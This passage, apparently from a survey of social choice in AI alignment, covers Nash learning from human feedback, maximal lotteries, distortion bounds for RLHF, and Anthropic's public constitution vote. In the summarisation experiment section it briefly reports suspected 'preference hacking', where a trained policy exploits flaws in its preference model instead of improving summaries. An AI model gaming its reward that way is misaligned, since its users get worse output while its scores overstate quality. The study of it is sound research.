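The simplest case is a dataset that contains every pair of responses exactly once. A Condorcet winner has then won all its recorded comparisons, and every other response has lost at least one, so an unrestricted fit ranks the winner first. But the "majority" on each pair is a single person, who may disagree with most of the population. The theorem therefore guarantees consistency only with the recorded labels, not with the public's preferences, and it probably explains little of RLHF's success. A simpler explanation is that annotators often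 agree on many everyday tasks.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that axioms about rankings and winners don't cover everything language models do, because a model produces a distribution over responses. They propose judging that distribution directly. One criterion is that it should preserve the ratios in people's preferences where possible, so a response favoured three to one over another should appear three times as often. Another is that it should treat subgroups fairly when their preferences conflict or form cycles. They found that RLHF can satisfy the first criterion but not the second.

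## Nash learning from human feedback: choosing without a single score

A reward model has to rank responses even when majority preferences form a cycle, whereas a language model can avoid ranking them by giving different responses on different occasions. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training the language model directly on win rates. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Training then searches for a policy that no other policy beats on average.

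### A game between two policies

Imagine two players who each choose a policy, π and π′. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and a random person picks the better response. The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π′), the average of P(y ≻ y′) when y comes from π and y′ from π′. The second player gets the remainder. Each player wants the policy with the best worst case:

π* maximises, over π, the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

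If both players choose π*, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Since the players are in identical positions, π* wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent.

In the Condorcet cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A policy that always produces the same response therefore loses two thirds of the time to one that always produces the response that beats it. If a policy produces A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its win rate minus its loss rate is (c − b)/3 against an opponent that always produces A, (a − c)/3 against one that always produces B, and (b − a)/3 against one that always produces C. At equilibrium, none of these can be negative. This requires a, b and c to be equal, so the equilibrium policy produces each response with probability one third.

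In the earlier example with five annotators, A beats each of B and C by 60 per cent to 40. Any policy that sometimes produces B or C loses on average to one that always produces A, so the Nash policy gives A all the probability, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit ranked B first.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also responds more smoothly to changes in the population. In their example, one group prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first group makes up 31.3 per cent of people and the others 34.3 per cent each, RLHF without a penalty always produces A. If the first group grows to 35.3 per cent and the others shrink, it always produces B. The equilibrium probabilities stay between 31 and 36 per cent in both cases. But this steadiness depends on the preferences forming a cycle. With only two responses,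 a rise in support for A from 49 to 51 per cent moves its equilibrium probability from 0 to 1.

The policy with the higher average score can have the lower win rate, even if the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and a language model can produce the best one only by producing the worst one twice as often. That mixture has an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middle response. Yet people prefer the middle response to a response drawn from the mixture 50.5 per cent of the time.

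### The penalty and the training loop

As in RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the trained policy near the model it started from. Each player now pays for moving away from π_base:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_base) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_base).

Munos and colleagues proved that this version has exactly one equilibrium. For a single prompt, the equilibrium policy π(y) is proportional to π_base(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ), where P(y ≻ π) is the response's win rate against the policy's own output. This has the same form as the RLHF solution, except that the response's score is its win rate, which changes with the policy.

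Suppose the base model produces A, B and C equally often in the five-annotator example. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 64 per cent, B 31 per cent and C 5 per cent. The penalty also smooths out the jump between two responses, since 51 per cent support now gives A a probability of 52.5 per cent. (The same τ restrains Nash learning more than RLHF, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 while scores have no such limits.)

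Each step of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt x and sample a response y from the current policy.
2. Sample a response y′ from an opponent policy.
3. Ask the preference model for P(y ≻ y′).
4. Make y more likely in proportion to P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ log[π(y | x)/π_base(y | x)], or less likely if that number is negative.

Training a policy against its current self, called self-play, can cycle. A policy that mostly produces A learns to produce C, then B, then A again. The average of all past policies converges, but storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of memory. The researchers' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses a single opponent that blends the current policy with the starting one. The opponent produces each response y with probability proportional to π(y)^(1−β) · π_base(y)^β. Setting β to 0 gives self-play, and setting it to 1 trains the policy only against the starting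 model.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that an idealised version of Nash-MD converges. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, whereas the paper's neural version takes simpler gradient steps and blends the two models' predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With the settings of the paper's experiment, τ = 0.008 and T = 10,000, the bound is 12.5, which is too loose to guarantee much.

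### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 92,820 human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. Their 3-billion-parameter preference model agreed with annotators about 78 per cent of the time on test data, compared with 76 per cent for a reward model of the same size. For the final comparison, they used a much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, instead of people to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies.

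| Opponent during training | Wins against starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Blend, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Blend, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| The starting model (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

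The policy in the last row trained only to beat the starting model, yet it beat that model less often than any other policy in the table did. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a policy exploits flaws in the preference model rather than writing better summaries.

The best blend won 59.8 per cent of its comparisons with RLHF, but this is weak evidence that Nash learning is the better method. The sampling error of at most 2.3 percentage points covers only the judging, and the uneven results between β = 0.125 and β = 0.5 suggest that training runs vary too. The two methods also relied on different learned models of preference. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show that the method works in practice, not that it is superior. The experiment also doesn't test how the method handles cycles, because the best blend beat every other policy in the comparison, so a simple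 ranking would have put it first too.

Other researchers soon developed related methods. Munos and colleagues point to an online version of IPO, which approximates the equilibrium by self-play, and to MTPO, which handles multi-turn conversations. MTPO's latest policy also converges, but at a speed that depends on the lowest probability the starting model gives to any response, which is tiny for a language model. Halpern and colleagues cite six preference-optimisation methods that follow the same self-play pattern.

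### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had already studied this equilibrium. Germain Kreweras introduced it in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984 under the name "maximal lotteries". If one response is drawn from a maximal lottery and another from any other lottery over responses, the margin by which people prefer the first response is at least zero on average. Others have since rediscovered the idea as the "game theory method" in voting and the "von Neumann winner" in machine learning.

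The link to Nash learning takes one line of algebra. Without ties, the margin of y over y′ is P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y) = 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1, so an average margin of at least zero is equivalent to an average win rate of at least one half. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the equivalence with ties allowed, counting each tie as half a win for each side. If annotators with no preference pick at random, ordinary forced-choice data already gives ties that weight.

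Its experiments used the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 and a prompt asking for a favourite colour out of three. The researchers generated 2,048 artificial comparisons for each population, then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with a self-play method. When the population matched the five-annotator pattern, the RLHF model almost always gave the colour corresponding to B, and the self-play model almost always gave the Condorcet winner. When the researchers removed the third colour, the RLHF model switched to the Condorcet winner and the self-play model stayed with it. With a three-way cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green. The results match the theory, but choosing among three one-word answers is far easier than finding an equilibrium over all possible essays.

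The paper also cites a proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule for choosing lotteries that meets versions of Arrow's conditions. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the rule doesn't produce a consistent group ranking. Independence also holds in a limited sense. The group's comparison of two lotteries depends only on the options in them, but the probabilities the rule assigns to those options can still depend on a third option. In the three-way cycle, A and B each have a probability of one third. If C is removed, A's probability rises to one, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

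### How common cycles are

If cycles are rare, a maximal lottery usually picks a single response, and its main advantage over RLHF is that it picks the Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles are nearly unavoidable. They first prove that, if no pair is tied, scores can match the majority preference on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They then ask how likely a cycle is when at least three annotators each rank every response.

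The simplest version of their model makes every ranking equally likely. With three annotators, any three responses then form a cycle with probability 1/18. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, so the chance that none forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or 0.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues proved that the probability of a cycle also approaches 1 when some responses are better than others, as long as the quality differences stay within fixed limits as responses are added. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists approaches zero, but more slowly. With three annotators, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses.

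A cycle among poor responses doesn't affect the equilibrium if one response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues proved that, assuming no ties, the equilibrium mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. Even then, the equilibrium can leave out some responses in the cycle.

But their assumptions weaken the case against reward models. Every annotator draws a ranking independently from the same distribution, the Luce model. Under that model, the chance that a random annotator prefers one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so a reward model could represent the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear only in the majority votes of a small panel, because a few random rankings can reverse the order of responses that are almost equally good. If a developer trained a policy on those votes, the variety in its answers would reflect which annotators happened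 to be on the panel.

Real disagreement can also produce cycles, as Condorcet's example shows. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses lead to a cycle, and they cite a real cycle that Kurrild-Klitgaard reported in 2001. Their estimate treats every division as equally likely, which nobody has reason to expect of real opinions. Cycles can be much rarer when opinions have some structure, as noted in the background section.

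For language models, the best measurement described so far is Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, which found only a small departure from what a single score can represent. The summarisation experiment also suggests that the departure is small. Its preference model could represent cycles but was only slightly more accurate than the reward model, and some of that gain may have come from processing the two summaries together.

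Failing to find cycles doesn't prove that there aren't any. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual statistical test, so that a developer has to show that preferences are consistent instead of assuming it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 55 per cent of comparisons. With this test, a developer would need about 420 comparisons of each pair to rule out an inconsistency at the usual 5 per cent level, so datasets with one judgment per pair have far too few.

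### Cycles in one person's choices

A single annotator can also have circular preferences. Suppose she picks the more accurate of two responses when she notices a difference in accuracy, and otherwise picks the better written one. A is better written but slightly less accurate than B, and B is better written but slightly less accurate than C. She picks A over B and B over C because each difference in accuracy is too small to notice. But she notices the larger difference between A and C, so she picks C over A. Toyoda cites a 1969 study by Amos Tversky that reported circular choices in people.

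Win rates can sometimes show that individuals are inconsistent. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if every annotator is consistent, the three win rates can add up to no more than 200 per cent. Three win rates of 70 per cent would exceed that limit. Within the limit, pooled data can't show whether annotators are inconsistent or are consistent but disagree with each other, and a preference model treats both cases the same. The distinction matters because a lottery may be a fair way to settle a disagreement between people, whereas an annotator who contradicts herself may just need a clearer question.

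### Objections to Nash learning

Halpern and colleagues defend leaving an answer to chance on the grounds that any fixed choice has to break the cycle somewhere, whereas a lottery reflects the unresolved disagreement. Language models usually sample their responses anyway. This defence is good when people disagree about which poem is best, but poor when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, because a developer should resolve that disagreement with evidence.

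The probabilities also don't reflect how much support each response has. Suppose four annotators rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, and four rank C, A, B. A beats B by 8 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 4, and C beats A by 6 to 4. The maximal lottery gives C 60 per cent, and A and B 20 per cent each. Yet A has as many first places as C and a higher average win rate. C gets the largest share because only B beats it, and B loses to A so heavily that a small share of A offsets B's advantage over C.

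Minorities can do even worse when there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but without a penalty, a response that wins 51 per cent of every comparison takes all the probability. Nor do win rates show how much people care, so in the Pell Grant example Nash learning would always leave the grants out. (Maximal lotteries do limit how much average satisfaction can be lost in the worst case, as the next section explains.)

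Training also takes more compute. A reward model can rank 16 responses with 16 scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 judgments. Nash-MD compares only one pair per step, but it still has to generate a second response each time, using two language models for the blended opponent. Developers also have to choose β, and in the summarisation experiment Nash-MD lost to RLHF when β was poorly chosen.

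The method also depends on the preference model. Its two estimates for a pair should add up to 1 whichever response comes first, but a language model that processes them in order may favour the first. Munos and colleagues see an advantage in later rounds of training, when a developer can keep the preference model and add new data, because a pair's true win rate doesn't depend on which other responses annotators compared. Reward scores, by contrast, shift with the mix of responses. The preference model's estimates are strictly independent of that mix only with unlimited data and a perfect fit. As the policy changes, it may produce responses unlike any in the training data, and the preference model's estimates for those could be wrong.

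Near-duplicates cause less trouble than they do for Borda's rule, but they can still change the result. If a developer adds an exact copy of B to the three-way cycle, B and its copy share B's third, and A and C keep theirs. Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can have a larger effect. Suppose A beats B with 51 per cent of the vote, and someone rewords B slightly so that it beats both A and the original B with 51 per cent. Without a penalty, all the probability moves from A to the reworded response. With τ = 0.1, a lead of one percentage point changes the odds between two responses by only about 10 per cent, so in practice the penalty would prevent most of that shift.

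## The distortion analysis: how much average satisfaction is lost by learning from comparisons

RLHF fits its scores to everyone's choices as if one user had made them all. Nash learning doesn't assume a single user, but the win rates it relies on don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how well these methods serve users on average. They judged a policy by its average utility across the population, known as utilitarian welfare.

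### The case for average utility

The best-known argument for this standard is John Harsanyi's, published in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that society's do too. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. From these assumptions he proved that society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

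The link means that society's utility can depend only on individual utilities. The other conditions determine the utility of gambles, so that a coin toss between two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs, both for each person and for society. Society's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of individual utilities, possibly plus a constant. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) likewise appeals to widely accepted axioms to justify adding up users' utilities in RLHF.

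Peter Diamond objected to the theorem's independence condition in 1967. Suppose two people want the last concert ticket equally badly. A sum of utilities rates tossing a coin no higher than handing the ticket to one of them. Diamond argued that the toss is fairer, so a society that cares about fairness would violate the condition. Amartya Sen challenged the conclusion, pointing out that the utilities in the theorem only represent people's choices among gambles, so their sum may not measure total well-being.

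The theorem also does not determine the weights. If we double all of one person's utilities and halve her weight, society's ranking stays the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we have a common unit of utility. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, which makes any such comparison a value judgement. Harsanyi replied that people make these comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes.

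Gölz and colleagues assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every user has the same choice sharpness, β. These assumptions put all users' utilities on a common scale. Two users who choose equally consistently therefore count as caring equally, even if one of them cares less and is just more decisive.

### What an even split can hide

Suppose β = 5. A third of users prefer response x to response y by 1.0, and the other two thirds prefer y to x by 0.216. The first group chooses x 99.3 per cent of the time and the second group chooses it 25.4 per cent of the time, so x wins 50 per cent of comparisons. A population indifferent between x and y would produce the same data. But x is better on average by ⅓ × 1.0 − ⅔ × 0.216, or about 0.19. If we swap the labels x and y, the win rate is still 50 per cent, but y is better by 0.19.

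The information is lost because the logistic curve flattens out. The first group's preference is 4.6 times as strong as the second's, but it moves that group's choices only twice as far from an even split (49 percentage points versus 25). If the curve were a straight line, the win rate would determine the average utility gap exactly. Halpern and colleagues note that with any other shape, two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities.

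Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility result, described earlier, used people who always pick the response they prefer. Here the choices are noisy, and the noise carries some information about how strong each person's preferences are, but combining different people's choices still loses some of that information.

The Bradley–Terry formula can also fit every individual user but not the mixed population, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out. Suppose half of users are indifferent among three responses, and the other half prefer A to B and B to C by 0.5 each. At β = 5, A beats B in 71 per cent of comparisons, and B beats C in 71 per cent. From those rates, the formula implies that A beats C in 86 per cent of comparisons, but the true figure is 75 per cent.

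### The smallest loss that any method can guarantee

A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility. Gölz and colleagues let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so none of the loss comes from small samples.

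Voting theorists have used this measure since 2006, mostly for voters who choose without error. In that setting Borda's rule has infinite distortion, and so does every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. Noisy choices make the picture much less bleak. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

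which is close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning attains this limit exactly. RLHF does worse, even without a KL penalty, when it simply picks the response with the highest Borda score. The table gives the limit for several values of β, and the range in which their theorems place RLHF.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit for any method, attained by Nash learning | RLHF without a KL penalty |
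|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because slight and strong preferences then produce nearly the same choices. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis, because both fit the same scores.

To prove the limit, Gölz and colleagues constructed a population whose comparisons give no information about which response is best. At β = 5, 2.47 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response. The rest get 0 from a and 0.01 from each of the others. Every pair of responses then splits the users' choices evenly, but a has an average utility of 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the average of 0.0098 for any other response. If there are hundreds of other responses, a method that can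 only pick at random will almost never pick a.

Guessing wrong lowers the average user's satisfaction by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is large because every response gives most people almost no satisfaction.

The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. In the example with x and y, suppose each user gets 0 from the response she likes less. Then x averages 0.333 and y averages 0.144, a ratio of 2.3. Now suppose each user gets 0.5 from the response she likes less, the gaps between the responses are half as wide, and β is 10. Every choice probability stays the same, but the averages become 0.667 and 0.572, and the ratio falls to 1.17. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no natural zero, so anyone who uses distortion has to choose one.

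### Trapping the curve between straight lines

The proof for Nash learning replaces the logistic curve with two straight lines. Take β = 5 and a user who prefers y to y′ by d. She chooses y with a probability of at most ½ + 1.25d, because the curve is steepest at an even split, where its slope is β/4. The probability is also at least ½ + 0.493d, because the curve lies above the straight line that joins its values at gaps of 0 and 1. Together, these bounds give an inequality that holds for every user, whichever response she prefers:

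P(y ≻ y′) − ½ ≤ 1.25u(y) − 0.493u(y′).

The right-hand side is linear, so averaging over the population replaces each utility with its average. If y is drawn from the Nash policy and y′ from the policy with the highest average utility, the left-hand side is at least zero, because no allowed policy beats the Nash policy on average. The best average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times the Nash policy's.

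This argument works for any set of allowed policies that includes all mixtures of its members, so it still holds when training must keep the model close to its starting point. It also doesn't depend on how often the developer has each pair compared. The proof for Borda's rule has to go through the other responses in the data, so it uses the inequality twice and squares the ratio.

### RLHF near its starting point

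RLHF loses these guarantees once training has to keep the model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues showed this with an example like this one. Suppose β = 10 and one user in about 2,200 gets a utility of 1 from response b and 0 from a and c. Everyone else gets 1 from c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b. Almost all the recorded comparisons involve c, which nearly always wins. Because of the few users who like b, it beats c in 0.050 per cent of comparisons, and a beats c in only 0.035 per cent. RLHF therefore scores b above a, although a would win 73 per cent of direct comparisons with b.

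This does no harm if the language model can learn to produce c. But suppose the starting model almost never produces c, and the limit on KL divergence prevents training from changing that. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b, and users get about 1/220 of the average utility that a would have given them. In a similar example with β = 5, the loss is only a factor of 3. In general, the worst-case loss grows exponentially with β, and it can have no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently.

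The example also requires an extreme mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. For b to score higher than a, the response c has to appear in the comparisons about 3,000 times as often as a or b, yet the starting model must hardly ever write it. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. It also shows that, for a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores, distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to β times B, where B is a limit on the log ratio between the mix of responses in the data and the starting model's output. If the two match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

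A developer can come close to a match by sampling the compared responses from the model it is about to train. Reusing an old dataset, or one built from other companies' models, makes a mismatch more likely. Nash learning's guarantee holds with or without a match, as long as its win rates are accurate.

### Leaderboards

Chatbot Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to people's choices between two models' answers, so it ranks models the way RLHF ranks responses. A model's average utility here means how useful it is to a random user with a random task. According to the table, if β = 5, another model could have about 3.5 times the average utility of the one in first place. Gölz and colleagues add that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and that for some ways of pairing models the gap has no upper limit. They leave open whether Copeland's rule or a maximal lottery would produce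 a better leaderboard.

Bradley–Terry scores can fit the votes well without reflecting such a gap in average satisfaction. In the population where votes split evenly on every pair, equal scores fit the win rates perfectly, but one option is 2.53 times as good on average as the rest. Xing's finding that one score per model explains Chatbot Arena's votes almost completely is therefore not evidence that those scores rank models by usefulness. But nobody has shown that the actual leaderboard is badly wrong.

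### Losses outside the worst case

All these results describe the worst possible population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the rescaled ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. For each of six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and parents, they compared the group's average utility with the best that any single mixture of coffees could give it.

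Training one policy for everyone raised average satisfaction overall but lowered it for several groups. At β = 4, ordinary Nash learning had a distortion of 1.27 for the group it served worst. Brodkey and colleagues' method, GLHF, reduced this to 1.09. GLHF is a form of Nash learning that can give different groups different mixtures, and it extends the worst-case guarantee (2.07 at β = 4) to every group at once. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, also better than ordinary Nash learning.

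A policy that uses each user's group can beat the benchmark. If half of users like only A and half like only B, every fixed mixture of A and B has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that gives each user the option their group likes can reach 1.

The coffee study suggests that typical losses may be far smaller than the bounds, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer. The study also assumes that a top rating counts as the same amount of satisfaction for everyone. Gölz and colleagues' analysis is also limited because it treats one prompt at a time and, unlike a real reward model, lets every response have its own score.

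### What richer questions add

Average utility also ignores how satisfaction is spread across people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but an egalitarian standard prefers the first. One such standard, Nash welfare (unrelated to Nash learning), multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. For two people, the first response gives 2 × 2 = 4 and the second gives 3 × 1 = 3. Another egalitarian standard subtracts a penalty for inequality from the average.

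A developer with either kind of goal can collect more than one bare choice per person. What they can learn from the extra data depends on what they are willing to assume.

| What the developer records | Assumption | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| One choice per person, over a wide range of pairs | Utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and everyone's weights have the same overall size | Which response has the highest average utility |
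| Two choices per person, or one that also shows whether the preference is strong | The same | How utilities are spread, and so which response is best by an egalitarian standard |
| Each person's favourite of three responses | Utilities follow a joint normal distribution | Relative sizes of average differences, and which responses appeal to the same people |
| One choice per person and the time it took | Stronger preferences lead to faster choices | The average preference |

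The first two rows come from *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026). Suppose responses differ only in brevity and formality. We can draw each person's weights as an arrow of length one, with brevity on one axis and formality on the other. The developer asks each person to compare pairs that differ in random directions, and records the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one. When these directions are averaged over many questions, the parts perpendicular to the person's arrow cancel out. The result points the same way as the person's arrow and has the same length for everyone. Averaging over people then gives the direction of the average arrow, which is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

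This is consistent with the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved. If all the arrows have the same length, someone who barely cares about one pair must care more about another, and their answers about other pairs reveal this. The equal-length assumption fixes how much each person's utility counts relative to another's.

One choice per person can't show how divided people are, though. Suppose half of a population likes brevity, the other half dislikes it just as much, and nobody cares about formality. In a second population, people are divided in the same way over formality and don't care about brevity. Every possible comparison splits both populations evenly, so the developer can't tell which population it has, even though a very short answer would divide the first and not matter to the second.

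A developer can tell the two populations apart by asking each person to compare two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the shorter response is slightly more formal than the other, and in the second pair it is slightly less formal. Everyone in the first population picks the shorter response either both times or neither time, while everyone in the second picks it exactly once. Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. A single comparison is also enough if it records whether the preference is strong, as many datasets already do. Once developers know the distribution, they can optimise for Nash welfare, penalise inequality, or choose a set of responses so that most people like at least one of them.

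The developer learns less by simply repeating a question. Suppose each user in the example with x and y answers twice, with independent noise each time. About 37 per cent choose x both times, 37 per cent choose y both times, and the rest switch. Half of an indifferent population would switch, so the developer learns that users are not all indifferent. But a population with x and y swapped would give the same figures. The developer needs a third answer from each user to tell the two populations apart. In the original population, 34 per cent then choose x every time and 28 per cent choose y every time.

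The training method also has to use the information about which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues proved that even with many comparisons per user, their limit still applies to every method, including Borda's rule and Nash learning, that gives little or no probability to a response that loses to each of the others by majority vote. With a small change to the example with response a, a loses to every other response by majority vote but still has by far the highest average utility. A developer who wants to maximise average utility must therefore sometimes choose a response that loses every majority vote.

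Asking people to choose among three responses reveals how their tastes for those responses are correlated, which asking them to choose between two does not. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this, assuming that utilities across the population follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose responses A, B and C have the same average utility, so that people split evenly between any two. If the people who like A also like B about as much, C is the favourite of half the population. If tastes for the three are unrelated and vary equally, C is the favourite of a third. Knowing these correlations helps a developer predict what one user will like from what she has chosen before.

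Under this assumption, pairwise comparisons are enough to show which response has the higher average utility. A normal distribution is symmetric, so the majority always prefers that response, and a lopsided population like the one with x and y can't occur. Even choices among three responses can't show who is worst off, because adding the same amount to all of one person's utilities changes none of her choices, however many responses she sees.

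Response times could help when some users have much stronger preferences than others. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person accumulates evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. In the simplest version of that model, the third of users who strongly prefer x would decide in less than half the time the others take, so the even split would no longer look like indifference. The method recovers the population's average preference without any record of who made each choice.

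Standard datasets don't include response times, although recording them would take little extra work. Times also depend on more than strength of preference. A long response takes longer to read whatever the annotator thinks of it, and an annotator who clicks quickly because she isn't paying attention would appear to have strong preferences.

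## Public consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI: who is asked and how answers are combined

Besides collecting judgments of individual responses, Anthropic and OpenAI have consulted the public about how their models should behave in general. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. Disagreement remains a problem even with written rules. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a constitution is itself a product of combining preferences, and someone still has to decide what happens when its principles conflict.

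Conitzer and colleagues' argument for using social choice theory in alignment raises four questions about any public consultation: who takes part, what form their input takes, how it is combined, and what it governs. Anthropic and OpenAI answered these questions differently.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 adults in the United States | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries |
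| Form of input | Short rules that participants wrote and voted on | Rankings of four responses to a prompt, with reasons |
| How it was combined | A formula that rewards support in every opinion group | Researchers and a language model inferred rules, and staff chose among them |
| What it governed | The harmlessness training of an experimental model | The wording of the Model Spec |

### Anthropic's vote on principles

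Anthropic ran its experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team recruited a sample that matched American adults by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because the survey company's tools didn't track it. The team also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

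Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding any. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as keeping the model up to date with the news, which left 275 statements.

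To choose among these, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the second:

score(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s).

The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 per cent support in each.

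The paper reports 708 members in group A and 386 in group B, which add up to more than its stated sample of 1,002. If 99 per cent of group A and 72 per cent of group B agree with a statement, nearly 90 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores 0.71 and fails. A statement with 86 per cent support in each group scores 0.74 and passes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If 2 per cent of participants are blind and spread evenly across both groups, their united opposition lowers a statement's support by about two percentage points in each. The participants did adopt a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, but its adoption depended on the goodwill of everyone else.

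Before training, the researchers merged similar statements by hand so that an idea wouldn't count for more because several people had submitted it. Clones cause the same problem for Borda's rule. The researchers also reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a language model compares pairs of responses using such instructions, and its choices replace human judgments of harmlessness.

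The public's constitution shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. It emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human comparisons used to teach helpfulness.

The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. People who compared the models found them about equally helpful. The models' harmlessness scores differed by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. The difference was barely significant, and it is unclear which model did better, because the paper calls the score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the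 table.

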